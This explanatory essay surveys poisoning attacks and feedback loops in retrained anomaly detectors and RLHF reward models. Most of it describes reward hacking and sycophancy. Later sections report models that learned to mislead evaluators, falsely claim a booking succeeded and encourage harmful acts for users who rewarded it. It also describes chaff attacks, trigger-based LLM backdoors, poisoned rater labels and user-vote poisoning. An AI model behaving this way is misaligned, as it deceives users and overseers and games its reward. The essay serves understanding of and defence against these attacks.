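In practice, detectors are usually retrained in batches. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, designed a gradual attack on a detector that retrains weekly. The detector monitors the volume of traffic on every link of an internet provider's backbone for floods that could put a victim's computers out of service. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. On Abilene, a US research network, four patterns captured most of the variation in traffic. The detector treats these patterns as normal, subtracts them from each new measurement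 and raises an alarm if too much is left over.

An attacker who wants to send a flood along one route through the network without setting off the alarm first sends extra, useless traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more, so the detector may learn the variation as one of its normal patterns. If it does, less of the real flood is left over after the detector subtracts those patterns.

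Rubinstein and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of information. The least informed adds chaff at random times. A better-informed attacker, who can see the current traffic y on the first link of the route, adds chaff only when y is above a chosen level, typically the average. The amount is

$$\text{chaff}=\left(\max\{0,\;y-\text{level}\}\right)^{\theta}$$

where θ controls the strength of the attack. Adding to the peaks and leaving quiet periods alone increases the variation efficiently. The researchers also gave one attacker complete knowledge of the network, including future traffic, to find the limits of this kind of attack, though they considered such an attacker unrealistic.

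In the boiling frog attack, named after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. Sending it all in a single week would be faster, but the detector might flag it, and the operator removes flagged traffic before training the next version. Training on one week's chaff makes the detector tolerate more the next week. As with the centroid detector, the current model determines what data the next one is trained on.

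By increasing the chaff gradually, the attacker could make the detector miss as many floods as in the one-week attacks, with far less chaff. This took longer, but a companion paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, describes the increase in duration as only moderate. With moderate amounts of chaff, the detector began to perform little better than guessing. The attacker did not need to supply all the traffic, because ordinary traffic continued throughout. The attack was easier because the detector relied on variance, which a few extreme values can greatly increase. As a remedy, the researchers used a measure of spread that is less sensitive to such values.

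### A limit for labelled data

With independent labels, the detector no longer determines what it learns, but the attacker's share of the data still matters if the attacker can get some false labels into it. Under the worst-case limit from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε once the attacker's share reaches ε/(1 + ε). Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state.

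A small example shows where this limit comes from. Suppose a spam filter can already classify all mail except one kind of newsletter, which makes up 1% of mail. Honest sources supply 10,000 examples, including 100 of these newsletters with the correct label. The attacker adds 100 more with the opposite label. The training data now contains 100 of the newsletters labelled "spam" and 100 labelled "ham", and it would be identical if the true label were reversed. Whichever label the filter chooses, it could be wrong about 1% of all mail. The attacker has supplied 100 of the 10,100 examples, which is ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 1%.

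Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same. If the attacker's data and everyone else's both grew tenfold, the filter would have 1,000 votes on each side. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that the limit holds for any number of examples and for every nontrivial learning problem.

An attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt can do much more harm than random mistakes. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that when mistakes flip labels at random, many learning methods can still become as accurate as desired, provided that the error rate stays clearly below one half. Random mistakes would spread across all 10,000 emails, so the correct labels would outnumber them on every topic. The attacker instead concentrates the false labels on one topic until there are as many of them as correct ones.

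Solving Kearns and Li's limit for ε gives ν/(1 − ν), the ratio of attack data to honest data, which is also the ceiling on displacement. For the centroid detector this ratio limits how much harm an attacker can do, but in Kearns and Li's result it is an error rate that no learner can guarantee to beat. An operator can't treat that error rate as a safe maximum, because a badly designed filter may do much worse, as SpamBayes did under the dictionary attack.

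### When the number of poisoned examples matters more than the share

All these results suggest that more clean data makes an attacker's job harder, since the attacker must add more poison to keep the same share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this isn't true of some backdoors in large language models.

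The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models trained on proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean text in some cases, and trained 72 models in total.

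The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this did not dilute the attack.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In another test, they trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar results once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

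These findings are consistent with Kearns and Li, because a backdoor barely changes the model's overall error rate. The trigger almost never appears in ordinary text, so a model can behave perfectly on ordinary inputs and still fail whenever the trigger appears. For the same reason, most clean text probably provides no evidence against the backdoor. Ordinary traffic pulls the centroid detector's mean back, but a billion extra words without the trigger don't teach the model how to respond to it.

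Even SpamBayes behaves this way with rare words. In the earlier example of the supplier's name, adding another 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails that never mention the supplier would leave the poisoned score almost unchanged. More legitimate emails from the supplier would lower it.

An operator therefore needs to know what the attacker is trying to change. The attacker's share of the training data is a sensible measure when attack data and ordinary data both affect the same average or verdict. If the attacker only wants to control a rare kind of input, it is more informative to compare the number of poisoned examples with the number of honest examples of that kind, since even a large training set can contain very few honest ones.

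When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into each batch of training data, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that learning it takes a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, which would favour an attacker who spreads the poisoned examples across more batches.

Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, and how much it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training developers normally do before release. They also tested only simple behaviours, so more complicated ones might take more poisoned examples.

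## Reward models retrained on the policy's own outputs

If a policy generates all the data used to retrain its reward model, its share of that data is 100%. An attacker with the same share of a centroid detector's retraining data could move the detector without limit, but how far the policy can move the reward model depends on the labels its outputs receive.

### One round of iterated RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. In the basic version, developers collect human judgements once, fit a reward model to them and train the policy against that fixed model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the outputs usually improve at first by both human standards and the reward model's. Later, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls, which is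 called overoptimisation. By then the policy relies on exploits, which are features that raise the score without improving the output.

Iterated RLHF tries to prevent this by refreshing the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the procedure. For each prompt x, the current policy writes two outputs, A and B, and a rater picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model R, which gives every output a score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way of relating scores to choices, the probability that a rater prefers A is

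$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{R(x,B)-R(x,A)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model R to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Next, developers train the policy to increase

$$R(x,y)-c\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

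π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes output y, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability before this training. The second term penalises outputs that have become much more likely, and c sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over outputs is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

The newly trained policy then generates the pairs for the next round. Developers can fit the next reward model to only the newest pairs or to a dataset that grows with each round, as in the formal version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They can either restart the policy from its original version each time or continue from the latest one.

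### The policy compared with a spammer

| | Spammer | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Writes its own messages, but not all of their headers | Writes every output, usually for prompts that the developer chose |
| Labels | Can get some false ones through fake reports or misleading messages | Usually controls none, because raters, an AI judge or a checking program supply them |
| Selection | Can craft messages that the operator is likely to select | Limits the choice, because the developer can select only from what it wrote |
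| Share of new data | Usually small | 100%, unless the developer adds examples from elsewhere |
| Aim | To get mail delivered or blocked after the next retraining | No plan needed: training favours outputs that score well now |

Whether control of the examples or of the labels matters more depends on what the model learns from each.

### Why supplying every example does not decide the labels

The centroid detector was trained without labels, so sending it many similar requests moved its mean towards them. But a reward model learns from choices between outputs, and how often a pair of outputs appears does not necessarily affect what the model learns about that pair.

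Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, and the pair appears n times in the training data. If the reward model gives A a probability P of winning, the pair adds on average

$$n\left[-0.8\log P-0.2\log(1-P)\right]$$

to the training loss. This is smallest at P = 0.8 for any n above zero, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.39 points for A. If the policy started producing this pair 50 times as often, n would grow fiftyfold and the best score difference would stay the same.

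Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a general version of this for models that influence their own future training data. The best prediction for each input stays the same however the model changes the frequency of inputs, as long as every input still appears. So if the labels are accurate and independent of the reward model, the reward model learns the raters' judgments of whichever outputs the policy produces.

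The argument also assumes plenty of data and a reward model flexible enough to fit every comparison. A reward model that is too simple can learn the wrong preference from correct labels. Suppose raters like answers of about 200 words, but the reward model can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better. If the policy's answers run from 50 to 150 words, the reward model learns that longer is better. Training then pushes the policy towards 500-word answers, and when the reward model is retrained on labels for those answers, it learns that shorter is better.

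Independence of the labels matters too. In Hardt's simplest case, the average label for an input is a mixture of its true quality f* and the current model's prediction f_t. Retraining then gives

$$f_{t+1}=\alpha f^*+\beta f_t$$

where α and β are the weights of the two parts. With fully independent labels, α is 1 and β is 0, so one retraining recovers the true quality regardless of what the earlier model predicted. Suppose instead that raters can see the current scores and mostly defer to them, so that α is 0.1 and β is 0.9. The error then shrinks by a tenth each round, and 35% of it remains after ten rounds. If α is 0 and β is 1, the new model just reproduces the old one.

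*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model retrained without independent labels on the policy's new outputs. The model estimates the average score that the policy's outputs will get on a prompt, then labels outputs above this estimate good and those below it bad, leaving out the closest cases. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks still rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. It had already learned from preference data, and the extra training may have helped it apply those preferences more consistently. But if it overrates an exploit, it will tend to label outputs with that exploit good and then be trained to score them even higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that systems relying only on their own reward signals often fail to develop a reliable evaluator and still need human preference data from outside.

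### Comparisons that disappear

Even perfect raters can judge only the outputs they see. Suppose the reward model overrates flattery, and the policy flatters the user in a share p of its outputs. Raters can compare flattery with its absence only when exactly one output in a pair contains flattery. If the policy generates the two outputs independently, the probability of such a pair is 2p(1 − p).

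The table shows how many such comparisons 1,000 prompts provide. The last column is the number of prompts for which a developer could find such a pair if the policy generates 16 outputs per prompt.

| Share of outputs with the exploit (p) | Useful comparisons among 1,000 random pairs | Prompts with a useful pair among 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 16 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 20 | 149 |
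| 100% | 0 | 0 |

While the exploit is rare, the reward model's retraining data contains little evidence against it. If raters are right 80% of the time, there is a 36% chance that at least one of two labels is wrong, but the majority of 500 labels will almost certainly be right. Evidence becomes scarce again once nearly every output contains the exploit.

When 100% of the policy's outputs use the exploit, in this case flattery, the labels contain no direct evidence about it. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so if flattery adds three points to both, the bonus cancels out. The reward model could overrate flattery by any amount and still fit the labels equally well. Raters may dislike both answers, but they can only record which one is better.

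Exploits can spread this far in practice. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write stories against a fixed reward model. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, so two stories picked at random would almost never differ in whether they contained it. In a separate counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. At that level, two replies picked at random would still differ in whether they began with "Okay" about 48% of the time.

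Less variety in the policy's outputs also makes the policy harder to correct. Baldo and colleagues used a training method that compares each output's score with the average score of other outputs for the same prompt. If all of these outputs contain the exploit, its effect on the scores cancels out in this comparison too. Even a corrected reward model would then not train the policy to drop the exploit until the policy happened to produce an output without it.

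The timing of a refresh therefore matters. A comparison is useful here only if one output contains the exploit and the other doesn't. If the exploit's share of outputs rises from 0.1% to 99% within one round, raters see about two useful comparisons in 1,000 before the rise, when most pairs have the exploit in neither output, and about 20 in 1,000 after it, when most have it in both. Combining the two sets gives only about 22 useful comparisons in 2,000. Developers could instead pair each new output with one the older policy wrote for the same prompt, which would make about 989 of 1,000 pairs useful.

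*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that developers can design a way of sampling outputs before training starts that ensures near-optimal coverage in all later rounds. This result offers some theoretical support for using data from outside the current policy.

A related problem affects reward models that learn whether answers are right or wrong. On easy prompts, a good policy gives mostly correct answers, so the new data contain few mistakes to learn from. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) gives more weight to whichever kind of answer is rarer for a prompt. This helps when mistakes are rare, but not when there are none.

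### Four rounds with ideal labels

Wolf and colleagues tested how much repeated refreshes help. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main reward models had 70 million, both tiny by 2026 standards. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and policy. They scored the policy with the gold model on 2,000 instructions it had not trained on.

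Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once training moved the policy far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances, provided the researchers restarted the policy from its original version each round.

Training the reward model on all the pairs collected so far worked best. By the fourth round, that was about 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000, so part of the benefit probably came from having more data. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 pairs also did much better than those from the first round, which suggests that fresh outputs help even without more data. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far was no better than using the latest one, except with larger reward models.

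Continuing from the previous round's policy was riskier than restarting. The policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning the policy's outputs had become less varied. That fits the problem of disappearing comparisons, although they didn't measure how many useful pairs remained.

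The gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method tested. The test was also favourable, because the same gold model labelled the pairs and scored the final policy, so the labels could not be biased relative to the scoring standard. If human raters consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, every new reward model would learn that preference, and this kind of experiment would not reveal it.

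### Updating the policy and reward model together

Some newer systems refresh the reward model much more often. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter policy. The offline version collected all its labels on outputs from the original policy. A periodic version retrained after every 25,600 labels, and an online version updated the reward model and the policy after every 64. The periodic and online versions both did much better than the offline version with the same number of labels.

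Their best system also chose more informative pairs. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 outputs, and the system requested a label for the pair on which 100 variants of the reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the offline version trained on 200,000. Choosing from 16 outputs could also help against a common exploit. If 99% of outputs use the exploit, it raises the possible number of comparisons between an output with the exploit and one without it from 20 to 149 per 1,000 prompts. But this works only if the variants disagree about the exploit. If they all confidently overrate it, the system may never select the comparison that would correct them.

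Asghari and colleagues also found that frequent updates don't guarantee stability. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive amount to the policy's training signal. Like Wolf and colleagues, they used one simulated rater both to supply the labels and to judge the results, so their experiments also don't test the effect of biased labels.

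In mathematics, a program can supply the labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every step of the policy's training, using a program that compares final answers with a known solution. About 96% of the answers this program accepts are correct, but it rejects many correct answers written in an unusual format. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

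| Source of reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.93% | 38.50% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.91% | 24.80% |
| Checking program alone | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.02% | 42.69% |

Training against the fixed reward model left both policies much worse than before. For the Qwen model, the reward rose nearly to its maximum while accuracy on one benchmark collapsed, a clear case of overoptimisation. Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but the results were only about half a percentage point better than with the checking program alone, so most of the benefit may have come from the independent labels.

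It is also unclear how the updates stopped the exploits. Hong and colleagues took each correct example from the policy's outputs, then had another model alter it to create the incorrect one. The policy's own wrong answers, which would include any exploits, never entered the reward model's new training data. The system also skipped any question for which the policy produced no answer that the program accepted, so the reward model learned nothing new from those questions.

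*CoRe* (2026) adds outside examples to the training data of reward models for video generators. With a fixed reward model, the score rose while image quality declined. The paper argues that the main cause was a lack of labelled examples of the new kinds of video that training produced, rather than general inaccuracy. It therefore keeps refitting the reward model on both real videos and the generator's latest samples. The real videos ensure that the generator doesn't supply all the training data, and they still provide a comparison if all generated videos develop the same fault.

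A single refresh may not be enough. In their counselling task, Baldo and colleagues collected outputs that showed the policy's exploits, turned them into about 15,000 new pairs, and added these to the roughly 30,000 they already had. They retrained the reward model on all the pairs and trained a new policy against it. Again, the reward model's score kept rising while quality on an outside benchmark rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. The retrained reward model's accuracy on test data had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so the problem was not visible from test accuracy.

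The labels in that experiment were not fully independent of the old reward model. The preferred answer in each new pair had to avoid the known exploits and also score in the top quarter according to the old model, so the new pairs may have preserved some of that model's other mistakes. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, so they did not test whether further refreshes would have caught the new exploits.

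A system that left the reward model unchanged and adjusted the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 recent outputs and could write a penalty for a suspicious pattern. The policy finished with a benchmark score of 3.80, compared with 3.37 without the penalties. But the system could only respond to exploits that had already appeared. Replies beginning with "Okay" became more common at the same rate as before until the language model wrote a penalty specifically for that opening.

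### Whether repeated retraining settles

If each refresh changes the policy and each new policy changes the data for the next refresh, the process might never settle. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this problem for any model that affects its own future data. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces gives the same model. If a reward model were stable, developers could train a policy against it, collect labels on the policy's outputs, refit the reward model on those labels and get the same reward model back.

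Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a small change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of that loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

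When the data change too much in response to the model, retraining can cycle forever. In one of their examples, a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining produces predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. If developers trained the crude reward model that judged answers by length only on the newest labels, it could similarly score longer answers higher in one round and shorter ones higher in the next. Keeping the older labels would probably dampen these swings.

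Wolf and colleagues note that RLHF generally fails the condition on ε, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy. Reward models are also neural networks, whose training loss usually lacks the required curvature. Without these conditions, convergence isn't guaranteed, but retraining may still succeed, and the policies that Wolf and colleagues restarted each round did improve. Theory for these systems still lags behind practice, and *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) describes most existing methods as heuristic.

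A reward model can stay the same each time it is retrained and still be wrong. If every output contains the same exploit, new labels provide no evidence against it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly warns that after the evaluator is updated, it and the policy may just settle into a better-hidden form of reward hacking. Adding outputs from other sources would let raters compare outputs with and without the exploit, but they would still have to recognise it as a fault.

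## Wrong approvals from raters and users in reward data

A reward refresh corrects an exploit only if raters or users mark it down. If they approve the exploit, the refresh trains the new reward model to favour it. Such approvals are the closest parallel to false "not spam" reports in webmail, because in both cases the label itself is wrong. Some wrong approvals come from attackers, but others are honest mistakes, and a policy can learn to produce outputs that cause them.

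### How wrong approvals change the reward

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in an exploit, and they prefer the answer with the exploit 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that best fits their choices is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

Collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't shrink this gap. With 100 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.40, so the reward model might end up almost neutral by luck. With 10,000, the margin is ±0.04, and the reward model will almost certainly favour the exploit.

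Training the policy can turn a small gap into a large change in behaviour. If training fully optimises the reward minus the KL penalty, it multiplies the odds that an output contains the exploit by e^(0.41/c), where c is the weight of the penalty. With c = 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, which takes an exploit from 1% of outputs to 37%. A refresh with the same raters would give the same gap of 0.41. If developers continued from the latest policy and measured the penalty from there, the next round would multiply the odds by 58 again, taking the exploit to 97% of outputs.

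Dishonest votes can also create such a gap where honest raters would have prevented it. Suppose honest raters prefer the exploit only 30% of the time, so 1,000 honest votes split 300 for and 700 against. An attacker who adds 400 votes for the exploit produces a tie, with 29% of the total. In general, if honest raters prefer the exploit a share q of the time and dishonest ones always vote for it, a tie requires a dishonest share of

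$$d=\frac{0.5-q}{1-q}$$

| Honest raters who prefer the exploit | Dishonest share of votes needed for a tie |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 45% | 9% |
| 49% | 2% |

An attacker therefore needs far fewer votes for an exploit that honest people already find tempting. These shares count only votes on comparisons that involve the exploit. If 1,000 of 100,000 honest votes involve the exploit, the attacker's 400 votes make up 0.4% of the whole dataset.

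Random mistakes do much less damage than a shared preference. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three people judged each pair of answers. A reward model trained only on unanimous judgements was 70.9% accurate on test pairs where all three agreed. Another, trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair, was 71.0% accurate. The unanimous training set was presumably smaller, but the result suggests that ordinary disagreement between raters mostly averages out.

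### Whether raters prefer agreement to accuracy

Sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is wrong, is the exploit with the most evidence about raters' preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves when preference data will produce a reward for it. Given unlimited data, a fully flexible reward model and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model favours agreeing answers over correcting ones on average if and only if the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answers are positive.

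A few outstanding corrections can lead a reward model to favour correction even when most votes go to agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but in the tenth the correction is so good that they choose it 99% of the time. The average log-odds for agreement are then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

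Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user who suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The reward models stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show whether refreshing them would have helped.

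In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to rate how strongly answers in three public datasets of human preferences validated the user. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time. Most often, the preferred answer and the rejected one were equally validating. When they differed, the preferred answer was more validating in 59% of cases in two of the datasets and 52% in the third.

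The 59% is close to the 60% in the worked example, but it doesn't measure a preference for sycophancy, because users are often right and the better answer then agrees with them. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the results differed between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, raters preferred the more validating answer 23 percentage points more often than the less validating one. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, the difference was −2 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't simply teach models to flatter. The choice of raters and their instructions seem to matter a good deal, so a refresh could reduce or increase sycophancy depending on who labels the new outputs.

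### Answers that mislead evaluators

Raters' error rates can also change during training, because the policy's answers change. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

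To reward the question-answering model, the researchers used either a reward model trained for that task or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
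|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, though the outputs were barely more accurate. The trained question-answering model invented or selectively quoted evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluator wrote.

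Wen and colleagues trained each model once and never refreshed the reward. In both question-answering experiments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from below half before training to above half after training. Asking more evaluators about a wrong answer would therefore have tended to expose it before training but confirm it afterwards. This means a refresh late in training could have worse labels than an early one, even if the same raters worked just as hard.

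Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training code may explain much of the result. The reward models scored answers without seeing the passage. The policy saw a version cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but could still learn to sound convincing. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the reward models' limited information was intentional.

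Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving it and a newer policy the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer policy and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text was not the only reason the results differed. They did not repeat the human study, test the task-specific reward model, or train on the programming task, where truncation affected about a third of the problems.

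The critique casts more doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers than on whether such answers fool people. The human evaluators could read the passage but still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. The problem is probably smaller than the original figures suggest for a developer who gives the reward model and the policy enough information to find the right answer.

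### Votes from users

User votes are cheaper than paid ratings, but the voters often have a stake in the answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks the question also judges the answer, because someone with a false belief may prefer an answer that repeats it.

A chatbot also knows more about its users than it usually knows about paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the consequences with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In each round, a model with 8 billion parameters talked to the users, then trained on their positive or negative feedback. In one scenario, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In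 another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they rewarded support.

The harmful encouragement appeared even when only 2% of users would reward it. The model learned to recognise those users from details in the conversation and treated the others normally. Their votes were far too few to outweigh honest ones across all users, but they were the only votes in these users' own conversations. A reward model given the same details could also learn a separate preference for each type of user, and more votes from other people would not correct it.

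This study collected new votes each round but used them to train the policy directly, with no separate reward model to refresh. It used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often real users do so. Later work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that models respond to personal details even without such training. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

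In April 2025, a similar problem affected ChatGPT when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

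OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small group of users went well. Such trials partly measure thumbs-up votes and users' preferences, so they can have the same bias as the reward. Microsoft's staff had allegedly faced the same difficulty when they reviewed a spammer's mail using statistics inflated by false votes. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It did not say how much of the change came from the votes, or whether it had retrained a reward model on the new policy's outputs.

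Nie and colleagues at Meta developed 15 versions of their chatbot model between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. During that time, they retrained the reward models on a growing collection of judgements about recent conversations. The retraining was necessary because a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in later live chats only 50% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. By late December, a retrained version was 67% accurate on the newest batch.

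Trained annotators supplied the main labels. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and used those predictions to select examples for the policy to imitate. According to Nie and colleagues, how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

Refreshing the reward models did not prevent every failure. A reward model scored version 12 unusually highly on user conversations, but active users engaged 2.9% less. Version 12 also used far too many emojis. The team changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data, and later versions used fewer. It also found that the reward model favoured English replies to users who wrote in Hindi, and collected extra comparisons to correct this. In both cases someone noticed the fault and changed the data. A refresh with the old guidelines and the same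 kinds of comparison might not have corrected either fault. Engagement was also Meta's measure of success, so an exploit that kept people chatting without benefiting them could have passed every test.

### Votes from attackers

An attacker who works as a rater can plant a backdoor in a reward model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who added a secret trigger to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as better. They trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons.

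Just 212 false labels, or 0.5% of the data, reduced the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring safe answers from 73% to 43% when the trigger was present. Accuracy on ordinary requests was unaffected. The policy was much harder to corrupt. About 5% of the labels, or roughly 2,100, had to be false before its safety training reliably failed in the presence of the trigger. Training for longer, or attacking only one harmful topic, reduced this to 3%. A developer who tests only the policy might therefore miss a reward model that is already badly corrupted.

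Rando and Tramèr ran a single round without a refresh. Honest labels in a later round would probably do little to remove the backdoor, since ordinary requests don't contain the trigger. If the developer kept the old comparisons, the false labels would also remain in the training data.

Users can poison reward data without being hired as raters. In a public chatbot, the policy writes every response, but users choose the prompts and may supply the votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, exploited this by asking a model to choose at random between an accurate statement and a false one, then voting for the false one. Because the model wrote the poisoned text, accepting only the policy's own outputs would not have protected the training data.

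In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about invented entities, the rate at which the model chose the false claim rose from 5% to as much as 65%. The number of false votes mattered more than their share. When the researchers planted 100 examples of fake financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false claims 73% of the time, up from 34%. Similarly, in experiments on language-model backdoors, a fixed number of poisoned documents worked in training sets of very different sizes.

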